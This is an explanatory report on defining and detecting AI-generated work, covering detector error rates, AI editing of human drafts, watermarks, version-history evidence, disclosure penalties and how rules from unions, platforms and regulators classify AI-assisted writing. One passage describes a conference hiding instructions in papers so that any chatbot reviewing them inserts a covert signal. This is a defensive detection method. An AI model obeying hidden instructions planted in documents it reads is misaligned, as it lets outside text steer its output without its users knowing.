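Detection software classifies a text by its wording. Many free detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because AI systems tend to choose likely words. Pangram, a commercial detector, is instead trained on large collections of human and AI texts. It divides a long document into passages, checks whether each looks AI-generated, and reports the share that do.

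The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of which were fiction. All three caught almost every passage that a model had written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of those in which the model imitated a particular author.

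General-purpose chatbots now detect AI-generated text about as well as specialised products do. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested both on 36,427 documents. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, the specialised detector Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results agree with Epoch AI's. When the literary magazine Granta asked Claude in May 2026 whether AI had written a prize-winning story it had published, many people mocked it. The method now looks much more reasonable, though the story's author was cleared of misconduct.

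A test with no errors doesn't prove that a detector makes none. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 of them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an organisation decide what error rate it can accept before it chooses a detector. In its comparison, only Pangram met a 0.5% limit on false accusations without losing accuracy.

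### Human drafts that AI has edited

The results are much less reassuring for people who write a draft and have AI improve it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews of scientific papers, all written by people by 2017, and had language models polish them without changing the content. They removed any polished review that was more than a quarter longer than the original. Some scientific conferences allow this kind of help.

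Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews AI-generated, and GPTZero labeled 3.4%. Pangram labeled about 75% of the reviews human, while GPTZero labeled only about 10% human and most of the rest mixed. A conference that banned all AI use would therefore miss about three quarters of these reviews if it used Pangram and about a tenth if it used GPTZero.

Detectors flag text much more often after heavier editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After a model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The instructions didn't limit the model to grammar, so many of these rewrites would probably go beyond what the EU counts as standard editing. The study generously treats them as a stand-in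 for permitted help.

The two tests suggest that a detector responds to how much of the wording a model replaced. The writer with the page about hospital waiting lists should expect a flag, because the chatbot replaced most of her sentences. The flag would be accurate about the wording, but it couldn't show whether she wrote the first draft, which is what matters to Amazon. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI rewrote, so a reader who takes the phrase literally will wrongly think AI wrote her page from scratch.

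Researchers also disagree about how much AI editing makes a draft count as AI writing. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on human drafts that AI had reworded, because their test data counted any draft that had passed through a model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited drafts, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the changes exceed a threshold. Neither definition is wrong, but a publisher that buys a detector gets its maker's definition, which may differ from the one in the publisher's contracts.

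Two detectors can also disagree about the same newspaper article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human. A study of 81 essays suggested that the detector Turnitin may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). A percentage from a detector is therefore poor evidence that a text has passed a threshold such as "substantially".

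Some newer tools try to judge who had the ideas, which matters for rules such as the NIH's on grant applications "substantially developed by AI". Desai and colleagues' test included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. The models did much better on AI prose based on a person's ideas, where the leading ones attributed the ideas correctly at least 95% of the time. These results may not hold for research proposals, though, because a scientist's hypothesis may resemble a model's when both drew on the same literature.

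### Writers working in a second language

Earlier research found that detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native speakers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) examined whether the style of the text could be one cause. They ran 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, before and after a professional human editor revised each one.

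The detectors' false-positive rates on documents from before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although no AI was used in either version. The study had no native-speaker group, so it can't measure discrimination against non-native speakers, but it shows that some free detectors react to style.

Commercial products seem to do better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. A teacher who uses the first free detector she finds takes a much bigger risk than a university that has compared several.

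### Ten thousand honest authors

Suppose a writing competition allows AI polishing but bans AI-generated text. 10,000 honest authors each enter a piece of about 350 words, roughly the length of the reviews Saha and colleagues tested. The number of false accusations depends mostly on how the authors wrote their pieces.

| What the honest authors did | Detector and its error rate | Honest authors accused |
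|---|---|---|
| Wrote without AI | Gemini 4 Carbon, 0.01% | 1 |
| Wrote without AI | Originality.ai, 4% | About 400 |
| Had AI polish their drafts | Pangram, 3.1% | 310 |
| Had AI polish their drafts | GPTZero, 3.4% | 340 |

Now suppose that all 10,000 polished their drafts and that another 500 people entered text that AI had written. Pangram would flag about 98% of the 500, or 490 people, along with 310 of the 10,000 who followed the rules, so 39% of the 800 people flagged would be honest. If only 100 people had cheated, it would flag 408 people, and 76% of them would be honest. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but a flagged person is much less likely to have cheated when cheating is rare.

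These rates apply to single short pieces. A book contains hundreds of passages, and a few wrong flags wouldn't make the whole book look AI-generated unless the author's style kept causing the same error. The risk is greater for someone who submits many short pieces if a single flag is enough to accuse her. In the admissions study, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of each year's pre-ChatGPT essays, but each applicant had written five, and 0.8% of applicants had at least one flagged.

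### Marks from the AI provider

A mark can be much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate because the AI system adds it on purpose. Besides signed metadata and watermarks, a provider can use fingerprinting, which computes a short code from a picture or recording and looks for a match in a database.

Many providers were slow to mark AI-generated content. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) audited 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 and adequate deepfake labelling in four. An audit cited in *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, probably the same one, found invisible watermarks in only eight of 50. These figures predate the EU's marking duty, so adoption has probably risen.

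Even when a mark exists, it doesn't always prove whether AI was used. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermark and fingerprint results, and only 20 gave high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder. Those 20 need either a valid signed record that matches the file or a watermark that leads to such a record. The researchers counted possible situations, not how often each occurs, so the result doesn't mean that a third of online pictures can be checked.

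Microsoft's researchers recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals, such as a possible fingerprint match, to forensic specialists. They also warn that attackers can make genuine content look synthetic. A newspaper that rejected every picture with an AI mark could therefore reject a real photograph of a crime.

A mark can prove that an AI system handled a file without showing how much the system contributed. This is why Meta labeled some real photographs as AI-made. A missing mark proves very little, because the text may be too short to carry one or may come from a system that doesn't add them.

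People who receive work can sometimes plant their own mark in it. Saha and colleagues describe how the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The instructions told any chatbot asked to review a paper to include a covert signal in its text. Finding that signal in a review is strong evidence that a model processed the paper and wrote the text, and the probability of error is known. This method works only when the person has to give the AI a document that the organisation controls, so a publisher couldn't use it to check a novel.

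### Drafts, logs and version histories

In 2026, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference combined a detector with records of the writing process. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the organisers ran the detector Pangram on 969 submissions, rejected 178, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule.

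Those 123 had to link to an online document with its version history and identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the most substantial AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. This evidence fits the rule much better than a detector score does, because the rule depends on who developed the argument. If the writer with the waiting-list page had kept her draft, the chatbot's reply and her corrected version, she could give the same proof in a few minutes.

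The organisers checked the detector first. It gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score of 50% or more, and it didn't flag copy-editing or translation in a test on ten short passages. Ten passages are too few to find an error rate of 3%, though the organisers rejected papers only if the detector flagged many passages. The larger weakness is that the 178 rejected authors, who had the highest scores and most needed to show their drafts, normally had no right to appeal. The conference let only people with slightly lower scores show theirs.

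Process records have limits too. A version history shows when a sentence entered the document, but not whether the author thought of it or copied it from another window. A chat log can show this if the author kept the whole conversation. Someone who writes on paper may have neither, and a rule requiring these records would favour people whose software keeps them. Chinese courts have already ruled against image makers who couldn't document their process.

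Buyers can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying in the contract which records the supplier must keep. A contract for a waiting-list study might require the consultancy to keep its dated drafts, interview notes and any chatbot conversations for two years after delivery. The buyer would still have to trust the records, but forging a consistent set is much more work than making one false statement.

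### Signed statements

Of these, only an attestation can cover every part of a definition, including whose idea a work was and whether a producer gave permission, and it costs almost nothing. But it shows only what the signer was willing to say, and the signer often has a strong reason to say it even if it is false.

The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied asked applicants to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero still flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written. Its error rate on older applications was about 0.8%, so false alarms can't explain much of that figure. The programme didn't check essays with a detector at the time, and many applicants may have guessed this. The study had no comparison group that wasn't asked to sign, so it can't show whether signing deterred anybody.

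An author's statement about AI use has to match the rule closely. "I did not use AI" is as unrealistic as a supplier's promise to use none. Someone who kept most of a chatbot's draft could still believe that "I am the author of this work" is true. Questions about particular acts are harder to misunderstand. A publisher could ask whether AI wrote any sentence that remains in the book, whether it translated any passage, and which tool the author used.

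NeurIPS used authors' statements about AI use to set the threshold for rejecting a paper. When an author denied using AI or made no declaration, the organisers rejected the paper if Pangram flagged at least half of it. The threshold was generally 80% or 90% for authors who had declared their use. This rewards disclosure, but an author with an unusual style who truthfully denied using AI would also face the lower threshold.

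### What it costs to admit using AI

Readers tend to mark down creative writing when they learn that AI was involved. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The penalty also applied when participants believed that a person had written the text with AI help. Much of it came from participants feeling that the work was less authentic.

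Smaller studies have more mixed results. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories with different author labels and found no systematic fall in average ratings. Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, found that people rated a story lower if it had an AI label, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. AI labels seem to lower people's opinions fairly reliably, but it is much less certain that they reduce sales.

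Workers can also lose standing with colleagues when their AI use is visible. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a human resources evaluator could see that they had used it. They also ranked other workers' profiles and had a financial incentive to pick the most accurate ones. A worker whose accuracy was 10 percentage points lower could still rank higher if she had relied less on AI. Employers who want honest disclosure therefore have to deal with prejudice among colleagues as well as managers.

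The penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on how much the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems used to review scientific papers did not give significantly lower ratings when authors declared AI help with writing, code or research. All of the systems marked down papers with a declared AI author, and some marked down papers with a declared AI agent. This strengthens the case against using a single label for AI help and AI authorship.

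Writers who don't disclose their AI use can still be penalised for it. Admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues could often recognise AI writing, though far less reliably than detection software, and gave lower scores to essays they suspected. After adjusting for hundreds of other differences between applicants, the researchers estimated that each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. A typical applicant who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays and lost about 3.5 points. Applicants who didn't use AI but whose prose sounded like a chatbot's could have been penalised too. The Reuters Institute describes writers who now deliberately add typing errors to look human.

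### When weak proof is enough

Many authors will still decide to say nothing. Suppose that declaring AI help would cost a freelance writer $600 in lost work, while a proven false statement would cost her a $10,000 contract. If she cared only about money, she would do better to lie whenever her chance of being caught was below 6%. Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* found that this gap widened when someone had used AI with little deliberate intention, because readers then saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less.

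By the same calculation, a rule can work without reliable detection. If the contract were worth $60,000, a 1% chance of being caught would be enough to cancel the saving from not disclosing AI use. A signed statement helps because the buyer no longer has to show that using AI was wrong, only that the statement was false and, depending on the contract, that the falsehood mattered. An agency that had promised a human-drawn mascot would have little defence if a former employee handed over the prompt used to make it.

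Evidence can also come out in a lawsuit or arbitration, where the other side can often obtain drafts, emails and chat histories that ordinary readers never see, and witnesses have to answer questions about them. Politico's journalists won partly because the company acknowledged that no editor had reviewed its AI reports, so they didn't need a detector.

Courts in civil cases usually ask only whether something is more likely than not. In the competition with 500 cheats, 61% of the people accused had broken the rule, so a flag alone might seem to meet this standard, even though 310 of the accused were honest. If there had been only 100 cheats, the same score would not have met it. The competition should instead use the flag to decide whom to ask for drafts. If nine in ten of the honest authors accused could produce convincing drafts and none of the cheats could, 31 honest authors would remain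 under suspicion alongside the 490 cheats.

Thirty-one would still be too many for a penalty as serious as a misconduct finding, and somebody would have to read 800 sets of drafts. That number might be acceptable if the only consequence were that an entry couldn't win. For most small jobs, no one will pay for that much checking, and a freelancer who hides a few AI paragraphs in a $300 article has little reason to expect a lawsuit.

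## The same work under every definition, as tools improve

AI help is now routine in some kinds of work, including scientific papers and software. Rules from 2023 therefore have to classify far more AI-assisted work than they did when they were new.

### How common AI help has become

The best evidence on professional writing comes from medicine. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tracked 379 words that became much more common after chatbots appeared, using about 1.2 million open-access papers. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. Even if every abstract that AI wrote or edited contained "these", AI must have been used on at least a quarter of abstracts to cause that gap. Using many such words together, the paper estimates that 89%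 of full papers that month showed signs of AI writing or editing. The estimate assumes that scientists' own vocabulary followed its earlier trend, but some may have picked up words common in chatbot output by reading it.

The share is lower on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 5 million pages and corrected for the errors of two detectors. It estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Old pages stay online, so the figure for new pages is probably higher. In the summer of 2025, a detector classified 9.1% of 186,000 American newspaper articles as at least partly AI-generated, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread,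 uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Of the 200 flagged articles the researchers read, seven disclosed the use of AI.

Figures on images come mostly from companies that sell the tools. Adobe (2026) reported in March that the average creative professional used AI to produce 43% of their images and other assets, and that 1% used no AI. In Adobe's (2026) June survey of more than 16,000 creators, 75% described creative AI as integrated into their work or essential to it. These figures don't distinguish a generated background from a picture made entirely by AI.

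In software, figures for AI's share of the work depend heavily on what they measure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

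Most of that code is therefore AI-generated if the test is who wrote the lines, and AI-assisted if the test is whether a person took part. According to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Pichai has since said that the share of code written by AI is no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

### Five versions of one text

The studies of papers and web pages put a sentence polished by AI and a page generated by AI in the same category. Most rules separate the two, but they draw the line in different places. Suppose a writer needs 1,000 words about hospital waiting lists and could produce them in five ways. The table assumes that she uses the AI herself, with permission where a rule requires it, and that the text takes whatever form each rule covers, such as a script, a book, a news article or an application to the National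 Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Rule | AI corrects the grammar of her draft | AI rewrites her draft | She edits an AI draft | An agent researches and writes it, and she approves it | AI translates her finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild contract | Her literary material | Her literary material | Her literary material | Probably hers, but a studio could argue that she prepared nothing | Her literary material |
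| US copyright | She owns all of it | She owns her draft and whatever survives of it | She owns her changes and any creative arrangement | Nobody owns it | She owns only the original text |
| Amazon | AI-assisted, no declaration | Probably AI-assisted, no declaration | AI-generated, declaration required | AI-generated, declaration required | AI-generated, declaration required |
| EU mark, from the AI provider | No | Yes, if the style, structure and meaning change | Yes | Yes | No |
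| EU label, from the publisher | Probably not | Yes, unless someone reviews it properly | Yes, unless someone reviews it properly | Yes, since approval alone isn't a review | Yes, unless someone reviews it properly |
| NIH grant rule | Allowed | Probably allowed if the ideas are hers | Depends on whose ideas they are | Not allowed | Probably allowed if the ideas are hers |

The rules treat corrected grammar almost the same way. However, the screenwriter needs the studio's consent if the corrector is a generative tool, because the consent rule has no minimum amount of use.

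The definitions disagree once AI rewrites the author's draft. Amazon looks at who wrote first, while the US Copyright Office looks at who chose the words. An author can therefore sell a rewritten book without declaring anything to Amazon, yet own little of the new wording if a rival copies it. Both rules can be right, since a bookstore needs a question that millions of authors can answer quickly, and copyright lets one person stop everyone else from copying. But the author may wrongly assume that a book Amazon counts as "AI-assisted" is legally hers.

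When she edits an AI draft instead, Amazon classifies the work differently, but the Writers Guild does not. The guild wanted to protect the pay and credit of writers who use AI, and a writer who lost her status by starting from a chatbot's draft would be cheaper to replace. The NIH wants to know whose ideas it is funding, so the order of drafting is only a clue, and an edited AI draft could pass if the ideas came from the scientist's own notes.

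The rules nearly agree again on the agent's text, which all of them except the Writers Guild contract treat as the machine's work. Under that contract, the same script would count as AI-produced if a studio executive had given the instruction. In the EU, the writer can publish the article without a label if she reviews it properly, even though nobody owns its wording in the United States. The 193 American newspaper articles that didn't disclose their use of AI might all have been lawful in Europe if editors had checked them properly, so a count of unlabelled AI articles can't show how often publishers break the EU's rule.

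The rules divide differently on machine translation, where the author supplies the meaning and the machine supplies nearly all the wording. Amazon's definition depends on who produced the wording, so it covers the translation. The EU's marking rule depends instead on the meaning, which is still the author's. The Copyright Office protects only the author's original text.

Amazon's approach disadvantages people who write in other languages. A Spanish author must declare an AI translation of a book she wrote alone, while an English author whose draft a chatbot rewrote just as thoroughly probably has nothing to declare. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority showed signs of AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. Surveyed researchers often report using AI to translate their drafts. Amazon's approach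 is easier to justify for novels, because readers pay partly for the choice of words.

### How the definitions fail

A low threshold distinguishes little once most work crosses it. If a medical journal had labelled every paper that AI had written or edited in any part, the same rule would have covered about 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% by December 2025, according to estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues. The Ziff Davis newsroom contract and the British government's question about bids both have thresholds this low.

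Asking about parts of a work would tell readers more than asking about the whole. In December 2025, about 68% of 255-word passages from papers' discussion sections showed signs of AI help, compared with 32% of passages from methods sections. Disclosure by section could help a reader who wants to know whether a person described the experiment, much as Spotify's separate credits for vocals and instruments can help a listener.

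An exemption for assistance fails in the opposite direction, because it covers more work as tools improve. Suppose an author gives an agent 200 words of notes to improve and it returns a chapter of 4,000 words. At least 95% of the chapter is new, but she could say that she created the content and used a tool to refine it, which is how Amazon describes AI-assisted work. In 2023, chatbots' short replies limited how far she could stretch that description. An agent that can research and write the whole chapter removes that limit.

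Keeping a person in charge doesn't solve this. In Adobe's June survey, 85% of creators wanted to keep the final creative decision, but a definition of assistance based on that decision would also cover the agent's chapter. According to eWeek's *Adobe Says 87% of Creators See AI Driving Growth*, 57% of creators also said that AI output usually needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it. For now, creators contribute to the work through that editing. If better tools make it unnecessary, they may contribute almost nothing except the final decision.

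Definitions that name tools or techniques go out of date more visibly. The Writers Guild contract names ChatGPT and Dall-E, but this does little harm because they are only examples of a general definition. The problem is bigger in the General Services Administration's June draft, which covers only large language models, and in California's list of eight minor edits, where "sharpening" a blurred face can now mean inventing one.

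Rules can avoid this by covering the result, whatever technique produced it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms, describes misleading images as "generated or manipulated" without mentioning AI. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, read this as covering computer graphics, Photoshop edits and even video game footage. One reason they used this broad reading in their own study is that people inspecting a picture increasingly cannot tell which technique produced it. The drawback is that the rule covers more, so a clip from a realistic war game could need the same notice as an AI video if it looks like real fighting.

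Failures of human review are harder to notice, because a person is still nominally doing the review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spent the same hours reviewing it as before, each line would get an eighth of the time. They may well use AI to review it, but a second AI system doesn't count as a reviewer under the European Commission's guidelines for published text. Medical papers offer some direct evidence of poor checking. Holzwarth and colleagues cite studies that found more invented references in scientific papers, all of which had human authors responsible for them, and take this as a sign that scientists sometimes fail to check what a model gives them.

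### Ways to repair a definition

Most rule-makers have some way to change their wording, but they have used it at very different speeds.

| Rule | Who has to agree to a change | What has happened to the first wording |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI label | Meta | Replaced after two months, in July 2024 |
| Valve's disclosure form | Valve | Revised after about two years, in January 2026 |
| Amazon's book rules | Amazon | Same definition of AI-generated since September 2023 |
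| California's AI Transparency Act | The legislature and governor | Rewritten after about two years, in September 2026 |
| Actors' film contract | The union and the studios | Revised in July 2026, after nearly three years |
| Writers' film contract | The guild and the studios | Same definition since 2023, and probably until May 2030 |

Renegotiation can fix a gap in a definition only if one side cares enough about it. The actors' union got studios to agree that replicas they build from a film's own footage count, which the 2023 wording had arguably missed. The writers' guild had the same opportunity two months earlier but used its bargaining power on its health fund. A union has to give something up for each change, so it is unlikely to prioritize an ambiguous definition that hasn't yet cost anyone money.

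The writers' contract runs for four years, which is a long time for this technology. AI agents became too capable for METR's tests within a year of GPT-5's release.

Regular meetings partly fill the gap. The guild and each studio can meet twice a year, or eight times before the contract ends. They could agree there on how to treat a script that a producer and a chatbot wrote together, but neither side has to agree to anything. The meetings would be more useful if studios had to bring figures, such as how many scripts they had started from AI material and what they had paid the writers who worked on them next.

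Guidance is quicker to change because one body can rewrite it without a vote. The US Copyright Office limited its finding about prompts to technology generally available in early 2025, so it can reach a different result for newer image generators under the same statute. The European Commission expects to revise its lists of edits as cases come in. Valve made a similar change when it stopped asking about efficiency tools. But the people who write the guidance usually also apply it, and the people it affects have little say. India would have the same problem if it made platforms follow its ministry's clarifications.

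Some legal duties change as tools improve, without any amendment to the law. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must reduce serious risks to elections, public health and similar interests, and their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective given the state of the art. A platform therefore has to do more as detectors and watermarks improve.

Platforms label much less AI-generated content than the technology allows. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of their AI origin. Among real posts on sensitive subjects, platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that the researchers' experts identified. Reading a signal already in the file is well within the state of the art, so the failure to label the other 39% of the signalled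 uploads is hard to excuse. But the Act lists labelling as one measure that platforms can consider, so they can argue that they chose others.

A duty to use state-of-the-art methods also updates only the methods. It can require a better watermark, but no advance in watermarking can determine whether a rewritten draft belongs to the writer. Someone still has to decide whether her notes, her edits or her approval makes it hers.

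### How the five bases perform

Definitions based on the tool do worst in the comparison of the five texts. One chatbot could have produced every version, so knowing which software was used doesn't distinguish the corrected draft from the agent's article. Tool-based rules still work for buyers who care about the software itself, such as a government department that wants to keep patient records out of a particular system.

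Process does separate the versions, and an author can apply Amazon's rule without a lawyer, but the rule depends on the work having a first draft. When Google's engineers steer an agent that writes, tests and rewrites code, they may give instructions before, during and after it works, and there is no good reason for the first step alone to decide how the code is classified. A process rule works better when it depends on something that matters at any stage, such as whether AI text remains in the finished book.

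Defining AI-generated work by human contribution gives the most sensible results in the table, because the writer's rights shrink as her part does and disappear when she only approves the text. This definition also takes the most work to apply, since the writer has to keep her drafts and somebody has to read them. Those records matter more as tools improve, because a polished chapter gives fewer hints about whether its author began with 200 words of notes or a full draft, but the test is still how much she contributed.

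The audience-effect test doesn't help with text. All five versions could look the same to a reader, and a false claim about waiting lists misleads her whoever wrote it. The test works much better for pictures and recordings, where viewers may believe that a camera was present. As generators become more convincing, such a rule covers more pictures.

Definitions based on responsibility have the opposite weakness from those based on process. They work equally well at every level of AI use, but they tell readers almost nothing about how much AI was used. If an editor really checks the agent's article, readers get a reliable article without learning that AI wrote it. That is reasonable for news, where accuracy matters most, but less so for a memoir or a grant application. Even in news, it works only if the editor has time to check, which is easier to verify than authorship because working hours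 leave records.

### Vague standards and precise rules

Rule-makers could avoid much of this repair work by drawing fewer lines in advance. On this view, a vague standard that judges or officials apply case by case ages better than a precise rule, because they can fit it to tools that nobody foresaw. Copyright is the best example. The Supreme Court applied the word "author" to photography in 1884, and the Copyright Office applied it in 2025 to an AI picture with a slice of cheese in it. Precise rules have a poorer record. India dropped its requirement for a label covering 10% of a picture before the rules took effect, and the EU's 200-token threshold for watermarks misses a long article written with AI one paragraph at a time.

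But a standard becomes clearer over time only if somebody keeps deciding cases under it. The US Copyright Office has registered thousands of works with AI material and published examples, so applicants can compare their own work with earlier ones. Courts have decided hardly any cases under Britain's 1988 rule, and after 38 years nobody knows how they would apply its originality test to a chatbot's text. The NIH's phrase "substantially developed by AI" is flexible, but a scientist can't tell from the notice whether she may use a model for two sections out of five.

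Decisions can also come after the tools have changed. Jason Allen's lawsuit over a 2022 picture was still undecided in July 2026, so even a clear ruling would mostly clarify how the law applies to older image generators. Waiting is harder for a freelancer than for a studio, which can pay for legal advice or avoid the doubtful use.

Some precise rules can also last. The NIH's limit of six applications a year and the newsroom bans on AI interviews will still be clear when models write applications and conduct interviews well, because they specify what people may submit or must do themselves. The precise rules at risk depend on details of the software, such as what counts as sharpening or how many tokens a reply contains. A legislature that wants certainty would do better to count people, hours or submissions than to describe features of a program.

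A vague phrase can also be applied quickly if the right person is available to interpret it. Politico's contract required notice of AI tools that "materially" affect journalists' duties, and "materially" is as open to argument as "substantially". The contract sent the dispute to an arbitrator, so the union didn't have to wait years for a court. He ruled in November 2025 on tools from 2024, while the company was still offering one of them to subscribers.
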